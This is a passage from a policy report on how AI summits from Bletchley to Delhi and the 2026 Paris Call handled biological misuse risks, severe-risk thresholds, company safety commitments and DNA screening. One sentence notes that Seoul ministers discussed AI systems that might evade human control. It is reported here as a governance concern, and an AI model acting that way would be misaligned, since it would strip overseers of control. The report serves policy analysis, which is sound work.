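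Rules have had a clearer effect on where companies sell their models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any of them, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the study's data ended.

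Light regulation does not guarantee stability for businesses either. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the American crackdown on Anthropic's models, AI executives who had backed deregulation complained that the government's improvised measures were worse than anything the previous administration had proposed. Austria reportedly urged the EU to try to attract Anthropic, and The Recursive describes legal predictability as part of Europe's appeal.

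Rules are probably more likely to push DNA orders abroad than the development of leading AI models, because a customer can change suppliers far more easily than a developer can move its researchers and data centres. The effect also depends heavily on whom a rule binds. If it applies only to suppliers in one country, they may lose business to competitors abroad. A rule for buyers, such as the White House's requirement that federally funded researchers use certified suppliers, applies wherever the supplier is. Conditions for selling a model work similarly, since a developer that moves abroad must still meet them or give up the market.

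If rules did drive much work abroad, countries would have a reason to adopt them together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists competitive pressure among the main reasons researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation alone, because states that fear falling behind may neglect safety. Shared minimum rules would reduce that fear only if each government believed the others were following them.

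## What did governments promise at Bletchley and Seoul?

At the first two AI summits, governments began to agree on what shared safety rules should prevent. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, they named biotechnology as an area in which advanced AI could do great harm. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers were more specific about biological weapons and planned to work out when a model would pose a severe risk without safeguards. Sixteen AI companies also made promises in Seoul.

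### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, agreed to the declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the think tank CSIS, nine of the countries at the summit, including China, Indonesia and Kenya, did not belong to the G7, the Global Partnership on AI or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Much of the earlier diplomacy on AI had gone through those three groups.

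*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) addresses biology only briefly. Its signatories were "especially concerned" about the risks of advanced AI in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and saw potential for catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". That wording could cover laboratory accidents, although the unintended problems they described were mainly AI systems that do not do what people want. They did not mention biological weapons, pathogens or the BWC.

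The discussions at the summit were more specific than the declaration. Participants in a session on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The early uplift studies gave this little support. Participants also concluded that the risk would grow as models improved, and that prediction has held up much better.

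The signatories' two main commitments were to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and to develop their own national policies, including ways to test models, more expertise in government and more openness from developers. They agreed to collaborate "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ. They also agreed to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. These promises would have been hard to break because they contained no deadline or measure of success apart from the next meeting.

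On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, from ten countries and the EU but not China, met companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and made a more practical plan. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned to make sure that outside experts tested advanced models before and after release, and to share the results when it was safe to do so. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute as part of this effort.

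Some participants wanted to go further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that governments make voluntary commitments legally binding and presume some models dangerous until shown to be safe. This presumption might apply only to models that reached a certain level of capability, which would then have to be shown safe before release. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

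### The leaders' and ministers' texts from Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ten countries were the same ones that had made the testing plan at Bletchley. In the declaration, the leaders gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. They also supported the new AI safety institutes and, in an annex, set out the cooperation that became an international network of institutes. Neither the declaration nor the annex mentions biology or weapons.

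The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a separate text, which contains the biological content. Mexico and New Zealand joined this group. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had all backed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign individually, though Ireland was represented through the EU.

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

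This was an advance on "biotechnology", because testers can look for evidence that a model gives this kind of help. The ministers also covered the whole path from developing a weapon to using it, so a model could cause concern without helping at every stage. But they did not define "meaningfully", which could mean anything from saving an attacker a week to making an otherwise impossible project feasible. They also limited the example to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and individuals. It would not cover a model that helped a government's secret weapons programme or contributed to a laboratory accident.

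The ministers then affirmed the importance of acting consistently with existing international law, including the BWC and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The resolution, adopted in 2004, requires all states to have laws that stop non-state actors from acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It closely fits the ministers' example and binds even countries that never joined the BWC. The ministers added no new duties, referring only to "each state's obligations", which meant those it already had. They did not say how either instrument should apply to an AI model.

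### The plan for severe-risk thresholds

The ministers' main promise about future work was to identify the thresholds at which a model would pose a severe risk without added safeguards. They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They aimed to do this by the AI Action Summit in France, less than nine months later, with contributions from companies, civil society groups and academics.

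On risk thresholds, the ministers stated only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. They could have met that ambition by circulating a discussion paper. They did not promise to adopt a threshold, to use the same one in every country or to restrict a model that crossed it, and they did not put any government or organisation in charge of the work. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, sounded firmer, describing countries as agreeing to develop "shared risk thresholds". In the press, *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024) reported that they would produce an internationally recognised threshold.

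The schedule was also tight because experts had not settled the basics of the subject. Between August and October 2024, researchers working with the OECD surveyed 166 experts and ran a public consultation. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported the findings in August 2025 and said it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

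### From a measured capability to a safeguard

Some companies were already using thresholds, so their policies show how government thresholds might work. METR proposed the general idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, before the Bletchley summit. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares twelve company policies.

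To set a threshold, a developer starts with a plausible route to serious harm. In biology, this might be someone with a science degree but no specialist training using a chatbot to make a known biological weapon. The developer then defines the threshold as the help a model would have to give for that route to become a serious concern.

Next, the developer tests the model, for example with exams, expert assessments or uplift trials. The developer tries to measure the most the model can do, because an attacker may get around its refusals. Testing only a version that refuses dangerous questions may show that the refusals work, but not what the model can do without them. Developers also need to watch for models approaching a threshold, because effective safeguards take time to build.

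Reaching the threshold triggers safeguards the developer chose in advance. Some limit what people can do with the model, such as by blocking dangerous requests or vetting users. Others protect the weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer is supposed to delay release or stop development.

OpenAI's policy has two such thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it can give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

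Whether a model crosses a risk threshold can depend on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a competitor had already released a model that gave the same dangerous help, a new model might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. Meta's approach is reasonable in that one more such model may add little risk, but if every developer used it, each release would make the next one easier to justify. Governments that wanted a shared threshold would have had to agree on a comparison, and a fixed one seems safer.

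They would also have had to decide whether to set limits on capability or directly on risk. A capability threshold might be whether a model can guide a novice through a difficult task. A risk threshold would state how much a model may increase the probability of a given amount of harm, such as an epidemic that kills a certain number of people. Risk is what governments ultimately care about, but nobody can measure it well, because deliberate biological attacks are rare and a model's effect depends on who uses it. The ministers' plan covered both kinds of threshold. A sensible arrangement would base the capability threshold on a judgement about acceptable risk, and then test models for the capability.

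### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. The 16 original signatories were:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), Zhipu.ai (China), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates)
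- **Canada and Europe:** Cohere (Canada) and Mistral AI (France)

Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two important Chinese developers of open-weight models, were not among the 20 companies.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how the company had chosen them and give specific examples. Companies were to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and keep their thresholds in line with international agreements those governments had joined. They also promised to assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.

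The companies' strongest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. This went further than anything the governments had promised. But each company would set its own thresholds, carry out or commission the tests, and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It could also change its approach later if it explained the change publicly. The full text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

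Publication still lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its own policy. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, predicted the commitments would help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them. Both comments appear in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

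The commitments do not mention biology, so each company could decide whether to include it. In METR's comparison, 11 of the 12 published policies covered biological threats in some form. The exception was Cohere's, which focused on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had praised the growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias in the Seoul announcement.

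### What the texts left out

Specialised biological models received very little attention. The governments' description of the most worrying systems at Bletchley could cover them, because it included "relevant specific narrow AI". But *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the UK government's discussion paper for that summit, left out AlphaFold and other powerful narrow systems. In Seoul, the companies limited their commitments to highly capable general-purpose models, so the commitments Google signed covered its chatbots but not AlphaFold.

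Starting with general-purpose models made practical sense because a few large companies made the leading ones and were willing to attend. Biological models come from many more places, including university laboratories that would not have been represented at such a summit. But this choice left out the type of model that Stanford researchers used to write phage genomes the following year.

Governments and companies also made no promises about DNA orders, laboratory inspections or the contract laboratories that could turn a design into a physical product. The ministers came closest to addressing the stages after design when they referred to the BWC and Resolution 1540. These gaps matter more because biology was not the main subject at either summit. At Bletchley it appeared beside cybersecurity and disinformation, and in Seoul the ministers gave more space to AI systems that might evade human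 control.

China's absence from the ministerial statement was the most serious diplomatic weakness. Chinese officials attended in Seoul in person and joined the discussions on safety, but China was not part of the agreements, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted. China still had duties under the BWC and Resolution 1540, and Zhipu.ai had signed the company commitments a day earlier. But at Bletchley, the Chinese government had endorsed only the general concern about biotechnology. It had not agreed that a model's help with biological weapons could be a severe risk, or joined the plan to decide when that help would require safeguards.

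## What did the Paris summit produce for biology?

The AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, produced no official agreement on biology. Governments adopted a general statement that does not mention biological weapons, pathogens or the severe risks ministers had described in Seoul. Biosecurity experts discussed those subjects at events alongside the summit, where they could advise governments but not commit them to anything.

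France wanted a different kind of summit from the first two. The "action" in its name meant putting AI to use, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism instead of risk management. The largest announcements were €109 billion of private investment in French AI, from Macron, and a €200 billion investment fund, from European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Both figures come from *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

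### The official statement

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is six numbered paragraphs long. The signatories set priorities such as narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. The more concrete results included a platform that nine countries founded to support public-interest AI projects and an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

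Safety takes up one short paragraph of the statement. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", a phrase that usually refers to false or misleading content. Elsewhere they called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" without describing a specific danger.

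The summit statement does not contain the words "biology", "weapon", "pathogen" or "threshold". It also omits "health" and "medicine", so the signatories addressed neither the dangers nor the benefits of AI-enabled biology. They affirmed respect for humanitarian and human rights law but did not mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which ministers had cited in Seoul.

A note limits the statement to civil applications of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". That would exclude a government's secret weapons programme. It does not explain why the statement doesn't mention terrorists and other individuals, because a chatbot or an online protein-design service is still a civil product when a customer tries to misuse it.

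A draft in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated three days before the summit opened, has the same paragraph on safety as the final version, so nobody cut a passage on biology in the last days of negotiation. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted on a text with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final version refers to the environment and the United Nations, so if the United States made those demands, the organisers met only the one on existential risk.

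The signatories' support for solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" affects biology indirectly. The signatories set no condition for a model with dangerous biological abilities beyond compliance with national rules, which are a weak safeguard once a model's weights are public.

### Who signed, and why two governments refused

The Canadian government's copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. News reports gave various totals, including 61 countries in TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025). The first list, in the French presidency's copy of the statement, added to the confusion. It includes Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and mixes governments with organisations such as UNESCO and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

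China, Brazil and Ireland signed the Paris statement, although none of them had individually signed the ministerial statement in Seoul. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

The British government objected that the statement did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", as a minister told a member of the House of Lords in July 2025 (Twycross, 2025). The UK had still signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

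Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell what the British government disagreed with in the statement, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The complaint about security is accurate, since the statement contains nothing specific on the subject. But the government didn't mention biology in its explanation either, so its refusal to sign is weak evidence that it was holding out for biological safeguards.

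The United States gave no official reason. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", as the Law Gazette reported. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions widespread speculation that the administration also disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

The UK and US positions conflicted. A stronger passage on security might have won over the UK, but Vance's speech gives little reason to think it would have persuaded the United States. Most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries, so even a good promise about general-purpose models would have had limited effect without their support.

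### What happened to the Seoul threshold plan

Ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the French summit. Much of the visible work took place at the OECD, which had helped survey 166 experts. In November 2024, researchers presented the preliminary results to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. An OECD summary (2025) records agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them.

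The survey participants disagreed about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, which is the part that would constrain a developer. Some members of the expert group also asked whether thresholds suit AI at all. They suggested that a speed limit makes sense where danger rises substantially above a certain speed, but that not every risk increases that way.

Schuett and colleagues published the full results in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. Most participants agreed that a company should disclose a breach publicly and inform the people most concerned, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Earlier publication would have given governments at the summit useful evidence, but would not have settled how a company should respond to a breach.

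The think tank CFG had urged countries at the summit to take the first joint steps towards standard international thresholds. The summit came closest to this with an official side event that the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held on 7 February, three days before the main meeting. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), refers to the Seoul plan and lists "greater international consensus" on risk assessment as an aim.

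The speakers included specialists in nuclear power and aviation, where regulators already use numerical limits. The US aviation regulator, for example, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Participants thought a similar figure for AI would be hard to set because the systems change quickly, do many different things, and have few past incidents from which to estimate a probability. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when discussion of its thresholds began. The analogy helps to show that a young industry can have limits, but reactors, unlike AI systems, do not have to be assessed for a wide range of possible uses.

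Participants discussed biology only as one of a group of risks. They observed that developers often set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. They warned against using the same standard where the quality of the evidence differs. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the discussion left open how to measure risks, how to coordinate the people involved and what to do when a model exceeds a threshold. The organisers invited further research.

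Neither the OECD's account nor the summit statement contains a threshold proposal from any government. Based on the published record, the Seoul plan lapsed without a decision to adopt or reject anything.

Governments could have discussed such a proposal in a working group on AI governance, which met for seven months before the summit and had members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group aimed to identify points of consensus and map the field, including safety frameworks. Mapping existing policies can help governments find gaps, but it does not establish when a developer should stop. The final summit statement omitted even the draft's reference to mapping.

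The companies had a firmer obligation, because they had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks before Paris. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the summit programme left out any follow-up. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city. At the OECD event, which was part of the official programme, staff from Google DeepMind and Meta did discuss how to set thresholds, but a panel discussion does not establish whether a company has kept its promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, notes that a civil society group published a tracker of the commitments after the deadline.

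### The RAND and NTI workshop

About 25 experts discussed biology in more detail on 11 February, at an official side event held by RAND and NTI. They came from AI safety institutes and other parts of government, AI developers and biosecurity organisations, mostly in wealthy industrial countries. Jaime Yassif of NTI and Sella Nevo of RAND chaired the meeting. Participants answered questionnaires beforehand, then held sessions on thresholds and safeguards, research priorities and collaboration.

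Their first piece of advice, reported in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, September 2025), was to move from broad scenarios to measurable indicators. A tester cannot directly measure a scenario such as "AI helps someone start a pandemic", but can measure the share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory task with a model's help.

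The participants then wanted to attach a planned response to each indicator, in what they called "if–then" thresholds. For example, if a model greatly increased novices' success at the harmless task, its developer would restrict access until better safeguards were ready. Agreeing on the response in advance makes it harder for a company to change the rules after seeing an inconvenient result.

Someone still has to choose the indicator and decide how much improvement is too much, and the published accounts of the workshop contain no figures. NTI reported that participants wanted technical experts to agree on red lines for unacceptable biological risk, and policymakers to support them. Their position was close to that of the Seoul ministers, but they had a clearer idea of the work involved.

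Safe proxy tests, like the harmless tasks in the later Active Site trial, were meant to supply some of the evidence. These tests are limited because success with a harmless organism may not carry over to a dangerous one. The participants also wanted to test specialised biological tools as well as general-purpose models, which went beyond the companies' Seoul commitments.

The participants also called for AI developers and biosecurity specialists to share information in ways that protect privacy. For instance, a company that had blocked a suspicious user could tell other developers about the pattern of requests without naming the person, which might help them improve their filters. The same person might still be able to open an account elsewhere, so governments would have to decide when a threat is serious enough to justify sharing an identity.

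RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* proposes eight actions, including forming "coalitions of the willing". Such coalitions suit the testing of general-purpose models, since a few countries have most of the expertise and the companies. They would work less well for screening DNA orders, because a customer could order from a supplier outside the coalition.

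Some of this work continued through NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, set up in 2024 ("AIxBio" means AI combined with biology). Workshop participants had suggested that AI safety institutes take part in it. More than 35 experts later signed a statement from the forum, and NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks* recommends that governments and private funders invest in safeguards for biological tools. NTI's *Risky Business* describes two later working groups on safeguards and risk assessment, with more than 50 experts in total. These subjects closely match those of the Paris workshop, but NTI already had the forum and would probably have continued this work anyway.

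The link to RAND's later work is weaker. In January 2026, RAND and the organisation Helena held a workshop in Washington where 22 participants developed ways to reduce biological risks from AI. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes the workshop but does not present it as a result of the Paris meeting.

### The IBBIS event on safety in the life sciences

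On the same day, a second biosecurity event took place at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university. Its organisers included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the think tank Pour Demain and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss-based body that develops standards for synthesis screening.

The programme, ENS-PSL's *Realizing the Transformative Power of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), lists speakers from Canada's AI safety institute and the European Commission's AI Office, as well as Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. It also lists Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

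IBBIS pointed out at the event that DNA screening is not harmonised. This usefully added to the discussion of thresholds, because screening can stop a dangerous project whichever AI model helped design it. But the summit statement does not mention DNA orders, and governments made no commitment in response.

There is no clear evidence that the event started new work. IBBIS had begun its standards project in January 2025, the month before, according to a copy of its standards page on Longterm Wiki. IBBIS, Johns Hopkins and Pour Demain later endorsed INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, which came out of talks among experts from the United States, China and other countries. But the talks' working group on AI and biology dates from May 2024, and the document does not mention Paris. The recommendations include screening policies for DNA manufacturers, their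 customers and the makers of desktop synthesis machines. Several Chinese organisations, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, also endorsed them.

### Was Paris a setback?

Campos and Touzet called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management", and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk. Participants discussed the new *International AI Safety Report* in a back room. Tegmark called the summit's statement weak and criticised it for not addressing security threats (Davies, *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Euronews).

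On biology, the documents support the critics. The Paris signatories took up nothing that ministers in Seoul had written about biological weapons, the BWC or thresholds. But the practical loss was modest, because the Seoul plan had never bound anyone to adopt a threshold and the companies' commitments remained in place. Governments mainly lost time and a natural occasion to compare proposals.

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* went too far in saying that the summit entirely ignored the Seoul promises. The signatories noted the companies' commitments, and an official side event dealt with thresholds. Tegmark thought countries had not signed the statement because it was weak, which fits the British explanation much better than it fits Vance's speech.

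The organisers also had a serious argument that if only a few rich countries set the agenda, the others may get neither the benefits of AI nor much say in its rules. In a summit speech published by the United Nations, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". An assessment on eTrade for all, a digital trade website, called the summit a success for moving the debate towards innovation and the public good.

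The claim of broader participation is correct. Fifty-eight countries signed, about twice as many as at Bletchley, and seven of them were African. The larger group could have mattered a great deal for DNA orders, where protection depends heavily on the least careful supplier, but the organisers did not use it to reach any agreement on suppliers or laboratories.

The summit also produced a new platform for public-interest AI, whose founders included Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India. The signatories said it would support work on data, models, computing power, training and audits, all of which could help a scientist studying a disease that drug companies neglect. But the statement does not mention such a project or set aside any of the platform's resources for health or biosafety, so the benefit to biology was only a possibility.

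The organisers arranged specific joint action where they made it a priority. The French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced a group of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, to reduce AI's environmental impact. A similar group on DNA screening or safe testing would have fitted the summit's emphasis on action and public benefit. It need not have disadvantaged the poorer countries the organisers wanted to include, which also have reason to fear an epidemic.

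The Paris summit disappointed more than just the people worried about catastrophe. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford welcomed the move away from the earlier focus on safety but still saw a lost chance. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, told Davies that the statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms".

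The critics disagreed about what to do next. Tegmark wanted the next summit to "reset the conversation". Campos and Touzet suggested two tracks, one for the most advanced models and one for AI's public benefits, with a new forum as a fallback. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals, and preferred dedicated talks on security, which the United States might accept because they would not require broad regulation.

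Biology suits a dedicated process better than most subjects, because testers, virologists and DNA suppliers need to settle technical details that leaders have no time for at a summit. Such talks would still need a way to bring their results to the wider group of countries, or the places with the weakest safeguards might never adopt them. The Paris side events had the experts but no way to do this. A year later, as leaders prepared to meet in New Delhi, Butchello wrote for NTI that AI and biology "still isn't getting the attention it needs".

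## What has summit diplomacy added since Paris?

Since the Paris summit, governments have agreed on two further general declarations on AI. Ninety countries endorsed the Delhi declaration of February 2026, which contains nothing on biological risk. The Paris Call of November 2026, which started with six countries, mentions biological misuse only as part of an acronym. The UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister have each proposed a wider agreement, which they hope to see in 2027, but so far they have only outlined what they want.

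### The Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration covers seven themes, including skills, energy use, AI in science and wider access to computing.

The Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers. In Paris, 58 countries signed the statement. Twelve of the Delhi countries are African, compared with seven in Paris, and the list includes Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the Delhi text after refusing to sign the Paris statement.

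The US and UK gave up very little by signing the Delhi text. The document is short but uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the signatories mostly "take note of" projects without promising to fund or join them. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and agreed that they needed to understand the subject better. An American administration that had warned against heavy regulation could easily accept those terms. The British signature is harder to explain, because the Delhi text is no better on practical clarity or national security, the UK's two complaints about Paris.

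The declaration does not mention biology, health, weapons, severe misuse or the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. Two of its projects could still be useful, though in ways the signatories did not ask for. The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, could include safe methods for testing models' biological abilities. Members of the International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which is meant to pool research capacity across regions, could agree on biosafety training.

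They also did not name a host, date or agenda for a fifth summit, whereas governments at Bletchley had agreed to meet again the following year.

### Why access and development came first

India had planned a summit about inclusion. Before it took place, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026) recommended voluntary mechanisms with some accountability, fair participation and results that suited India's strategic interests. The paper was written for MP-IDSA, an Indian defence think tank, so some people who work on security also preferred voluntary arrangements.

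Many other governments have similar priorities. *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier* (2026), an article also published by MP-IDSA, says that policymakers in most countries see the combination of AI and biology as a futuristic issue and spend their limited resources on more urgent problems. It warns that rules may then fall behind the use of the technology.

These priorities make sense even apart from lack of money, because a government with no large AI developer can do little about how companies in California or Hangzhou train their models, but it can bargain for computing power, training and access. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral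 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Access and biosecurity can also support each other. A country with its own computers and trained staff can check whether a model's safeguards work in local languages, or use AI to spot an outbreak sooner. The Delhi agenda's weakness was that it offered poorer countries access without help with its risks.

### Biosecurity at the Delhi summit

Butchello had asked policymakers to put AI and biology on the agenda in Delhi, starting with safeguards that developers build into the tools. As in Paris, the subject came up at panels but not in the leaders' text.

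The official programme had at least two such panels. One was the Atlantic Council and INHR's *AI Safety and Biosecurity in Asia*, on 18 February. Its announced speakers included a policy adviser from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a retired Indian general and a former American defence official.

Two days later, another panel discussed AI-enabled biological design. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) contains a report and transcript. A biosecurity specialist said governments had traditionally managed biological risk through physical controls, such as inspecting laboratories and restricting the movement of materials. The specialist said that researchers can now do much of the risky thinking before they enter a laboratory, and cited a RAND study as finding more than 1,500 AI design tools.

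The specialist did not want a single authority "sitting somewhere in Delhi" to oversee all this, because Indian institutions differ so much in skill and resources. The alternative was to train the institutions' existing biosafety and information-security officers and add questions about AI to grant application reviews. This would be cheaper than a new regulator and would reach projects before they start, but it would not cover people who work outside such institutions.

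Another panellist supported assessing tools before release, with stricter access to the riskiest and open access to the rest. An independent institute with formal links to governments would then review the risks every six months, and vetted experts would share the results at different levels of confidentiality. Six months is a sensible interval given how fast the models have changed, though few countries have enough specialists to keep it up.

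The panel also gave a practical reason to involve more countries in testing. One speaker said that language models trained mainly on Western data failed 20–30% of biological-safety benchmarks relevant to South-East Asia. The figure comes from one person in a panel discussion, but testers in Britain and the United States could easily miss such failures.

The speaker also announced a Global South network for trustworthy AI, with shared evaluation resources to follow within one or two years. If those resources are delivered, they will probably matter more for biology than anything in the declaration.

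### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. The meeting, which was separate from the AI summit series, produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a joint declaration by governments and companies.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the original signatories:

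- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The declaration stayed open for others to sign. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list of signatories but omits Sakana AI.

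*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Google and Meta had signed the companies' commitments in Seoul, so the Paris Call was a step back on this measure.

Its treatment of biology was a step forward from Delhi. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, with a particular focus on dangerous misuse "including in the cyber and CBRN domains". The term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) is the only reference to biology. The signatories did not mention the BWC, biological models or DNA orders. They also did not describe what kind of help from a model would be unacceptable, which the Seoul ministers had tried to do.

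Developers agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing arrangements, so a company could sign without changing anything it does. Elsewhere the signatories committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. This commitment is much firmer, but it only has force in countries that have such standards.

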